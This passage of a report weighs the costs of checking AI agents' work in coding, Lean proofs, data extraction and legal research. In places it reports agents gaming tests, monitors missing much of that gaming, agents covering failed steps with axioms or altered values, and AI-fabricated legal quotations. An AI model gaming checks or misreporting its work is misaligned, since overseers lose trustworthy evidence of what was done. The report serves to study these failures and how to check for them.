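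Now suppose that one passing draft in five is faulty, about the share that Yu and colleagues found. If each fault takes c minutes to fix later, relying on the tests takes an average of 5 + 0.2c minutes, which is more than an hour once c exceeds 275 minutes, or about four and a half hours.

The alternative is to read each draft as well. Suppose reading takes 15 minutes and catches three-quarters of the faults, and each caught fault takes 20 minutes to repair. The average is then 5 + 15 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05c = 23 + 0.05c minutes.

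| Later cost of a fault | Tests only | Tests and a 15-minute read | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 11 minutes | 25 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 hours | 29 minutes | 29 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 6 hours | 77 minutes | 41 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 16 hours | 197 minutes | 71 minutes | 60 minutes |

In the third row, the person who relies on the tests believes they have saved 55 minutes but has lost 17. Reading the draft seems to waste 15 minutes but saves 36. For a throwaway script, where a fault wastes half an hour, reading the draft takes more time than it saves.

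If people's own changes contained such a fault 5% of the time, the by-hand figure in the third row would rise to 78 minutes, about the same as the figure for relying on the tests. Reading would still be much better than either.

### What stronger checks cost

**Hidden tests.** Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from agents cut gaming to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their scores on ordinary tasks and prevented some of the gaming. Feedback involves a similar tradeoff. When agents could submit several times and see which tests failed, their average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on ordinary tasks and from 33% to 38% on impossible ones. A test stops being independent evidence once the agent has used its results to revise the code, so a team needs some tests that it runs only at the end.

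Letting agents stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Stricter instructions also helped, but all these results come from 2025 models. Automated monitors are a weaker safeguard, since AI systems reading the agents' records caught 86–89% of the gaming on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

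Tests written by someone who didn't write the code are less likely to repeat its misreadings of the task. But when another AI model writes them, they also reject good patches. Suppose half of an agent's patches are good and the team filters them with tests like GPT-5.6 Sol's. Out of 100 patches, about 25 good ones and 6 bad ones pass. The share of good patches rises from 50% to about 81%, but the team loses the other 25 good ones.

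People can write checks that catch more of this code, but it takes a long time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which open-source maintainers defined what they would be willing to merge, and each task took 40 hours of work. A patch is scored against a weighted list of criteria and gets zero if it fails any essential one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition says this accepts 81% fewer bad patches than SWE-bench Pro, but the figure is Cognition's own, and the company sells a coding agent.

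A benchmark can spread 40 hours over every model tested on it, whereas a team usually makes each change once. At 36 minutes saved per change, as in the six-hour row above, the team would need 67 changes to recover the 40 hours. Tests that protect existing behaviour can easily reach that number, because they run on every later change.

A property check tests a general rule on many inputs, such as that the program never crashes or that sorting a list never loses an item, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each input. Wu and colleagues describe a tool that looked only for crashes and memory errors and rejected 321 of 427 patches already known to be wrong. Adding it to an automatic repair system produced just one more correct repair, because rejecting bad patches doesn't create good ones. The tool could also wrongly attribute an old bug elsewhere in the program to a good patch. A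 rule can misstate the intent just as a test can, and so can the formal statements that computers use to check proofs.

**Reading samples.** A team that can't read every change can read a random sample to find out how far to trust its tests. Suppose it reads 30 of 300 passing changes, which takes seven and a half hours at 15 minutes each, and finds six faulty. The true share of faulty changes is probably between 8% and 39%. If a missed fault takes six hours to deal with later, reading every change is worthwhile when more than about 6% are faulty. Even the low end of the range is above that, so this team should read the other 270.

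A sample of reviewed patches is only as reliable as its reviewers. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 62% of them.

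## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A computer can settle whether a mathematical proof follows the rules, whereas experienced developers often disagree about whether a patch is correct. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language that leaves no step to the reader's judgement. A program called a proof assistant then checks it. Recent AI results in mathematics often come with a proof written for one such assistant, Lean.

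### How Lean checks a proof

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author states the claim, with "even" defined as "equal to twice some whole number". The proof is that if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions or earlier results. If the author writes 2(m × n) instead, the check fails.

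The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. An AI agent can fail ten thousand times, since only the finished proof has to pass. Someone who doubts the kernel, the program that checks the proof, can run a second one written independently. People can therefore accept a proof of several hundred pages from an author they don't trust without reading it, and checking the steps takes almost none of their time.

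### What people still have to read

A proof can pass Lean's checks and still be worthless, because Lean allows unproved steps. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry" and fill it in later. They can also add axioms, which are assumptions Lean accepts without proof, so an agent that can't prove a difficult step could declare it an axiom. These shortcuts are easy to find because one command lists everything a result assumes. The project *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, which proves a weaker theorem about fluids, reports only Lean's three standard axioms and no gaps.

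It is harder to tell whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. In January 2026, users of a Lean forum examined a public version of the Navier–Stokes problem in the thread *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026). The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow allow speeds to grow without limit in a finite time.

The code defined a solution as a fluid that fills some region, lasts for a time T and obeys the equations at every point of the region. It defined a breakdown as a solution that no other solution outlasts. The code's author had given the region a default value, apparently believing that no one could then change it, but Lean lets anyone replace a default. One user, Mirek Olšák, replaced it with an empty region. The equations hold at every point of an empty region, because it has no points where they could fail. A fluid in an empty region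 can last one second longer than any proposed breakdown, so Lean accepted a proof that breakdowns never happen.

The opposite claim was also badly written. In it, a solution lasts forever only if T, an ordinary number, equals infinity. No ordinary number does, so Lean also accepted a proof that no solution lasts forever. Olšák jokingly announced that he had solved the problem.

Another user, Jason Rute, said he worried more about small theorems that nobody examines closely than about famous problems, where experts would quickly scrutinize any claimed solution.

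Authors can make formal statements easier to inspect. A blog post by the company noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, describes an OpenAI release in which one file listed twelve main results and the axioms each one used. A reader could check those twelve statements, and any unusual definitions behind them, instead of 249 pages. AI systems can also help find bad statements. TauCetiProject, for example, tells its AI reviewers to look for statements that are true only because nothing satisfies their conditions.

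### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that about 10,000 agents had found a breakdown after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

Two weeks later, few mathematicians thought the result was wrong, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Their confidence came from the Lean code, since several of them called the 166-page paper virtually unreadable.

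People still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the official problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) pointed out. The prize problem allows an outside force on the fluid only if the force is smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already used forces that weren't smooth to find breakdowns in the related Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's friction. If the Lean statement had accidentally allowed rough forces and zero friction, their earlier result would have counted as a solution. An expert in the field can check for such slips far faster than they could read the paper.

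In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof with the corresponding paper and found several mismatches. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

Lean can accept a proof even when the written argument it was meant to formalise is wrong. In one small example, GPT-6 Astra was given a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and was asked to write that argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

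Bastounis and colleagues prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, and a mathematician can often tell whether a particular translation is faithful. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), by November Hansen thought the Lean code contained a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore appears to hold, but anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check it separately.

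The Lean version was also expensive to make. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, compares the 17 hours with an older estimate of 40 hours of human work per textbook page and concludes that formal proof has become about 10,000 times cheaper. But 166 pages at 40 hours each is 6,640 hours, only about 390 times as long as 17 hours, and many agents may have been running during that time. A comment under the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) puts the computing cost of the Lean version at $1 million to $2 million. At $100 an hour, 6,640 hours of human work would cost $664,000. The comment gives no source, and research papers probably take longer to formalise than textbooks, so people might well have cost more than the computing. The clear gain is in time, since one person would need more than three years to work 6,640 hours.

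### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

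About 42% of the main results in the AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs could be wrong.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, and the two proofs that depended on it couldn't have passed either. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal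 audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, have been corrected or withdrawn. This isn't an error rate, because it counts only the faults that people found quickly, and nobody can read 722 research papers in a few days. It also doesn't show how many of the seventeen had Lean proofs, so it can't be used to compare manuscripts with and without them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

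The bigger difference so far is in how much checking each group leaves for other people. Suppose that each of the 372 families has one main result, that an expert needs half an hour to check a Lean statement, and that reading a full proof takes two eight-hour days. Checking the 156 or so results with Lean proofs would take about 78 hours, and checking the other 216 would take about 3,460 hours. Nearly 98% of the time would go to the results without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

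Some of the best-known claims were still unconfirmed when OpenAI released the papers. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve efficiently, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release hadn't endorsed the findings.

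Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another Clay Institute prize problem, the existence of the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it, and until then nobody outside could check it by reading or by computer.

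### Programs proved correct

A proof assistant can check software in the same way. The formal statement specifies what the program must do, and the proof covers every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. But a reader commenting under *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* points out that such a proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may not describe what the person who wrote it wanted.

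The specification for a program that transfers money between accounts might require that the total never changes and that no balance falls below zero. A program that does nothing meets this specification, and so does one that pays the wrong person.

Suppose the author adds a rule to the specification that the sender's balance falls by the amount sent and the recipient's rises by the same amount. If someone sends £10 to their own account, the rule requires the same balance to both fall and rise by £10. No program can do this, so the attempt to prove one correct will fail, which may lead the author to the mistake. If a rule is missing, the agent can still deliver a program with a valid proof, and nobody notices the gap until somebody loses money.

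The time needed to write the specification counts towards S in the break-even condition. Suppose a program takes eight hours to write by hand. If the specification takes three hours to write and one to review, and an agent produces the code and proof unattended, delegation saves four hours. If the specification takes seven hours to write, delegation saves nothing. Proof is therefore most attractive when a short specification covers a long program. For example, a file compressor's specification can be one line requiring that decompression return exactly the original file. A program that leaves every file unchanged also meets this specification, but it is easy to notice that the files have not shrunk. A specification of a company's refund policy may be as long as the code that implements it, and people may disagree about what it should say.

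The comment adds that when proofs take less effort to produce, it is easier to revise the statement and try again, which should narrow the gap. This helps most when a failed proof or a surprising result shows the author what to change.

### Choosing which results deserve attention

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts, out of 722, that were connected to his field. According to Infobae, he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages, which Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called overwhelming.

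The choice of problems makes this harder. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suggested that OpenAI's model had posed them itself. A person who poses a question usually has a reason to want the answer, but a model can produce endless true statements that nobody needs. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help people judge which of its successes are surprising.

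The value of a Lean check also depends on what people want from the proof. An engineer who needs to know only whether a formula is true can rely on the check, provided the formula is stated correctly in Lean. Mathematicians also want methods they can use on the next problem. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks the proof could help the field, but only after serious rewriting.

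## Data extracted into a fixed format

In data extraction, an agent reads invoices, patient notes or research papers and fills in the same fields for each one, such as the date, the supplier and the total. It is usually easy to write down what is wanted, but a computer can check only part of the answer. This is nearly the reverse of a proof in Lean, where the computer can check every step and people have to check the statement. A computer can confirm that an extracted date is a real date, but to confirm that it is the date printed on the invoice, it would have to read the invoice too, repeating the agent's work.

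The argument for leaving agents unsupervised here is that software can check formatted data for free. A schema gives each field a name, a type and usually a description. Software can reject a record that has no total or has letters in a price. It can also check that the line items add up and that the supplier's number is on the firm's list, but none of these checks compares the record with the document it came from.

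### Valid records with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 AI models a text, a question and a schema to fill in. The output of the top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right and only 46.9% of its records were entirely right. In one example, a model lists a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the text supports only "country music artist", an error that no format rule would reject.

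The strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the expected answer was "American", and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The researchers work for a company in this market. A firm that accepts either wording would see fewer errors, but checking the format still wouldn't reveal the real ones.

Format rules help most with weak models. In *VAREX* (2026), a test of extracting data from documents, the smallest models mostly failed on format, for example by copying out the schema instead of filling it in. As models grew from 2 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the failures shifted to misread, invented and missing values. Models of that size are tiny by current standards, so most firms will face errors in the values rather than the format.

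Very large schemas are an exception. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models from late 2025 on filling in 369 fields from company filings, and none produced a valid record. Software detects invalid records immediately, so this failure does little harm. Across all the document types tested, about 73% of the fields in valid records were correct, and the valid records tended to come from the easier documents.

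### One batch of invoices, check by check

In this invented example, a firm has 1,000 invoices that would take 100 hours to enter by hand. An agent enters them and makes one error in each of 100 records. Software then runs a series of checks, and a person spends five minutes on each record that a check flags.

| Check | Wrong records flagged | Correct records flagged | Errors left | Person's time so far |
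|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format rules | 10 | 0 | 90 | 50 minutes |
| Totals and supplier numbers | 30 | 0 | 60 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Match with the purchase order | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 hours |
| Second extraction by another model | 20 | 20 | 10 | 13 hours 20 minutes |

The third check, reconciliation, compares the extracted record with one made for another purpose. It can catch a misread price that looks plausible. The 50 correct records it flags are invoices where the supplier didn't charge the agreed price, which the firm would want to know anyway. But reconciliation covers only what both records contain. A purchase order lists prices and quantities, but probably not the supplier's bank account. Patient notes and research papers often have no second record to compare against.

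After all four checks, 10 errors remain among 840 unflagged records. Comparing each record with its invoice takes 42 hours at three minutes each, or 4.2 hours per error. If a link opens the invoice at the right line and cuts each comparison to one minute, the total falls to 14 hours, or 1.4 hours per error. Checking every record is worthwhile only if an error wastes more time than that.

An agent that retries until its record passes can make these checks unreliable, as it can with software tests. If it misses a line item and the total doesn't add up, it might change another line to make the sum work. The record then passes with two errors instead of one. Sending the failed record to a person avoids this.

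### Extracting the data twice

In a systematic review, which combines the results of all the studies on a question, two people often extract the same data separately and compare their answers. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, tried this with two AI models on eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. Extracting 384 fields twice cost $3.22.

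GPT-5.2 alone got 56 fields wrong or incomplete. A person who reviewed only the fields where the two models differed would have had at most 42 to check, but would have missed between 27 and 42 faulty fields on which the models agreed. This review would therefore have caught roughly a quarter to a half of GPT-5.2's faults. Many of the missed faults were small omissions, such as an average without its range. The study is small, and the person grading the answers knew that they came from AI models.

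Another option is to pair one person with one AI system, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose replacing only the second human extractor and having a person settle the differences. Their two AI tools invented seven values, about 4% of the data, which a comparison with a human extraction would normally expose. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the AI system took 3.5 hours on 11 papers, while human raters took 25 to 30 hours. A person still has to do one full extraction, so this saves at most about half the human extraction time.

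Repeated human review can be very accurate. In *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications*, an AI model working alone got 95.6% of one set of values right, compared with 94.2% for graduate students and 99.6% for a process with several rounds of human review. The last figure may be too high because the researchers found the remaining human errors by looking at cases where the AI model disagreed, so they would have missed any error the model shared.

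### How much time is left after a human check

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared AI extraction checked by a person with extraction done entirely by people in six ongoing systematic reviews. The AI-assisted process was 91.0% accurate, compared with 89.0% for people alone, and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. Major error rates were similar, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without. The reviews collected about 148 items per study, so both processes made roughly four major errors per study. The models dated from 2023 and 2024.

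In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, extraction took 4.5 minutes per article with AI alone, 64.5 minutes with a human check and about 240 minutes by hand. The check took an hour, a quarter of the manual time, which is close to the 27% in GDPval.

Other studies found smaller savings. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial, people took 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Every answer was right in both groups, but there were only 20 answers. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers took 83 seconds per task with AI and 114 without, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 85% with AI.

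Results also depend on the material. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, an AI model extracted 14 facts from each of 40 invented cancer letters in under four minutes, with over 99% accuracy. A person took 134 minutes and was 98% accurate. Real papers are messier, and in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, average accuracy was 73%, a quarter of the cost figures were wrong, and every paper had at least one extraction error.

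Filling in some fields of a fixed format takes judgement, such as deciding which passages count as key findings. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) compared an AI model with a human reviewer under two sets of instructions. The model got 83% and 100% of citation details right, but only 10% and 16% of the items on key findings.

### Linking each value to its source

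If checking takes most of the remaining time, showing the checker where each value came from helps. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, built a system that returns each value with a quotation from the patient's notes. One click opens the full note with the passage highlighted. Four clinicians reviewed 20 patients each, half by hand and half by correcting the system's output. The patients typically had nearly 280 notes each.

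The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6, and accuracy rose from 68% to 89%. The gains were largest where the information was scattered. Finding the date of diagnosis took 13 seconds instead of 65, while smoking history took about as long either way. The study didn't test the same AI output without links, so it can't show how much of the time saved came from the links. One clinician also set the correct answers that everybody else was marked against.

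A link also lets software confirm that the quoted passage appears in the document and contains the extracted number. This check can't establish that the passage is the right one, since last year's revenue may be on the same page as this year's.

Links don't help with values that the agent missed. Neuse and colleagues acknowledge that the clinician can't see these, and someone has to search all the notes to confirm that a patient has no family history of cancer. This gap is serious because missed items were the most common error in both processes that Gartlehner and colleagues compared.

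Long lists have the same problem. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) found in *ExtractBench* (a different benchmark from the one by Ferguson and colleagues) that general-purpose commercial models often stop partway through a long list. Gemini 3.5 Flash was 87.9% accurate on short documents and 27.9% accurate on those over 50 pages. The researchers' company sells an extraction product that came first in their ranking, but truncated lists are easy to confirm. Software can also catch them when the document prints a total or row count to compare with the output.

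### Checking a sample

When there are many items, people can check a random sample and use it to judge the rest. If a share q of the items is wrong, the chance that k random items are all correct is (1 − q)^k. That chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/k, so if all k items are correct, the error rate is below roughly 3/k with 95% confidence. For example, if 100 sampled items are all correct, the error rate is below about 3% at that confidence level.

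Lijo uses the rule to work out when a person can stop checking. In the earlier example, where an escaped error took up ten hours, checking stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%. Certifying that the rate is below this limit requires checking 352 items and finding no errors. At three minutes each, this takes nearly 18 hours, about a third of the time needed to check all 1,000 invoices but under 4% of the time for 10,000. If one of the 352 is wrong, the limit that can be certified rises to about 1.3%. If the checker finds no errors but would spot only half of them, it is about 1.7%.

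The count also depends on whether an item is a single field or a whole study. A study with 148 fields and a 0.85% error rate per field has about a 28% chance of being entirely correct, assuming errors are independent.

Errors often cluster, so it is often wrong to treat them as independent. If a firm checks 350 fields from only seven documents and finds no errors, up to 35% of documents could still be faulty, because when errors in a document tend to occur together, the sample is closer to seven items than 350. A random sample can also miss a rare layout. If a supplier sends one invoice in 200, a random sample of 352 invoices has a 17% chance of including none from that supplier, even if the agent gets every one of them wrong.

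Errors that cluster in one type of field can be easier to catch once someone has found the pattern. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, and 79 of those errors concerned the number of participants. A person who checked only the participant numbers would have caught about four-fifths of the errors.

A sample with no errors also stops being good evidence of accuracy when the inputs change. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores show that a clean sample of short documents is little evidence of accuracy on long ones. Continuing to check a small sample gives some warning. If the error rate jumps to 5%, checking 20 records a week has a 64% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks.

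When a provider replaces the model, a firm has to restart its count of audited documents, but if it has kept those documents, it can run them through the new model and have software compare the answers.

### When the reviewer has the wrong error rate

Lijo also tested how an AI reviewer uses a stated error rate. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was asked to check briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, taken from their latest quarterly filings. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or two swapped digits. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

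When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it nearly always checked everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, three-quarters of reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, about half checked every figure, and at 10% and above, all did. Lijo's checking model instead predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. Partial checks had some value in a separate test, where one lookup caught about a third of the planted errors and three caught about half.

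Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the reviewer was given the true rate, no wrong figures got through. Based on the times given in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes later. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified but checked nothing.

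The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the harm came from failing to look up those lines. In another run, Lijo gave it no error rate, and it checked every line of all 20 drafts. Leaving out the error rate may therefore be safer than giving the reviewer a guess.

This experiment tested AI reviewers. Human reviewers may check only part of the work, get tired or ignore a stated rate. The experiment used one reviewer model, with planted errors and costs written into the instructions.

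Claude Haiku 5.5, which wrote the drafts, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. By the sampling rule, its error rate is below about 2.1%. A full check becomes worthwhile at 4.5%, so Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of filings. If each set counts as one item, the upper limit on its error rate is about 14%, which is too high to justify skipping the check.

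## Legal research and legal advice

A legal brief names the court decisions it relies on, so a person can compare it with its sources, much as they can compare an extracted record with an invoice. That comparison covers only part of a lawyer's work, though. Checking what an AI agent produces for a lawyer involves three questions:

- Does each cited case exist? A search in a legal database usually settles this in a minute or two.
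- Does the case support the point the brief makes? Somebody has to read the relevant part of the decision, and often the rest of it for context.
- Is the advice sound? Answering this takes another lawyer's judgment, and a court may not settle it until years later, if ever.

A citation to a real case can still fail to support the statement it is cited for. The court order in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) lists at least three real decisions that a lawyer cited for statements that don't appear in them. He cited pages 295 and 296 of one decision, which ends on page 295.

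Advice can also be wrong even when every citation is accurate. Suppose a memo accurately summarises five cases on whether an employer can enforce a non-compete clause but misses a new statute that bans such clauses. Nothing in the memo reveals the omission, so the reviewer has to repeat some of the research to find it, which takes nearly as long as the original work.

### The verification-value paradox

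Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any time AI saves lawyers is matched by a greater duty to check its output by hand, so its net value is often negligible. He reasons that AI systems have no reliable connection to the truth and that lawyers must not mislead a court.

Some judges describe that duty very strictly. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each over more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court didn't expressly find that AI had produced them. The judges wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer hasn't personally read and verified, whatever its source. Under that rule, using a more accurate agent doesn't reduce the time a lawyer must spend checking citations.

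But the rule also applies to briefs that lawyers write themselves, so reading the cases takes time with or without AI. Whether an agent saves time depends on how much other work there is. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases that take 20 minutes each to read, and three of the agent's citations turn out to be bad:

| | Unfamiliar area of law | Familiar area of law |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: finding cases and writing | 10 hours | 2 hours |
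| By hand: reading the cases | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| **Total by hand** | **20 hours** | **12 hours** |
| With an agent: instructions | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| With an agent: looking up 30 citations | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| With an agent: reading the cases | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| With an agent: replacing three bad citations | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| **Total with an agent** | **13 hours** | **13 hours** |

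The agent saves seven hours in the unfamiliar area and loses one in the familiar area. Yuvaraj's conclusion therefore holds when reading makes up most of the job, but not when finding the cases and writing take much longer than reading.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, on the Canadian legal website Slaw, criticizes Yuvaraj's paper for having no new data and no measurements of how long lawyers spend on each step. Yuvaraj also gives only a paragraph to lawyers who never go to court, and legal research is just one part of practice. A lawyer who uses AI to draft a contract has no cases to look up and would have read the final text carefully anyway. The article adds that lawyers already check the work of junior colleagues, so checking an AI draft may replace a check they would have done in any case.

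These are good objections to a general claim that AI has little value for lawyers. But the critic gives no timings either, and only asserts that editing a mediocre draft is faster than writing a new one. A lawyer commenting on the critique replied that invented cases are unusually slow to check, because confirming that something doesn't exist can take a long time. The lawyer added that lawyers also have to look for what the AI left out.

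The American Bar Association's ethics Opinion 512 may offer a way out of the paradox. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), the opinion allows a lawyer to check less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. A lawyer who hasn't tested the tool must either check everything or accept a significant risk. Testing is hard because a tool can be good at one legal task and bad at another, and because models change.

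The sampling rule from data extraction shows how much testing this might take. If a firm checks 100 of a tool's citations and finds no faults, the error rate is probably below 3%. But at 3%, a brief with 30 citations would have a 60% chance of containing at least one bad citation. To be confident that no more than one such brief in twenty contains a bad citation, the firm would need to check about 1,750 citations without finding a fault. A large firm could collect that many from its ordinary work, but a solo lawyer would struggle to.

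### How often AI tools get citations wrong

The best-known figures for specialised legal research tools come from a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They found that the tools hallucinated, or made things up, at rates of 17% to 33%, even though the tools searched real legal documents before answering. These figures describe earlier products, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

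Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which was once the default for free users. They gave each version the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

Early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one fake citation at the lower rate and an 87% chance at the higher one. Today's models may do better. But the test counted only the most obvious errors, so it missed citations to real cases that didn't support the argument.

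The newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark cited in more than 500 later decisions, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o version. A more obscure case may suit the argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to know it and so has more reading to do.

AI can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs written before 2022 and asked AI agents to find them. For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 caught about 84 and wrongly flagged roughly 120 other passages. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 caught about 63 and wrongly flagged about 20. GPT-5 was worst at spotting wrong page numbers, catching 53%, partly because free databases often lack official page numbers.

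These agents are useful for finding suspicious citations before a person starts reading. They also found more than ten mistakes that the people who wrote the original briefs had missed. But about one in four citations in the test was faulty, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms in a more carefully written brief.

Lawyers also have to check a brief after the last AI edit. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026) describes a Maryland case in which lawyers did their research in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, then used an AI system to edit the briefs, and it introduced inaccurate quotations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without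 reading it. The judge found seven fabricated or misrepresented quotations in it.

### A brief with 14 invented cases

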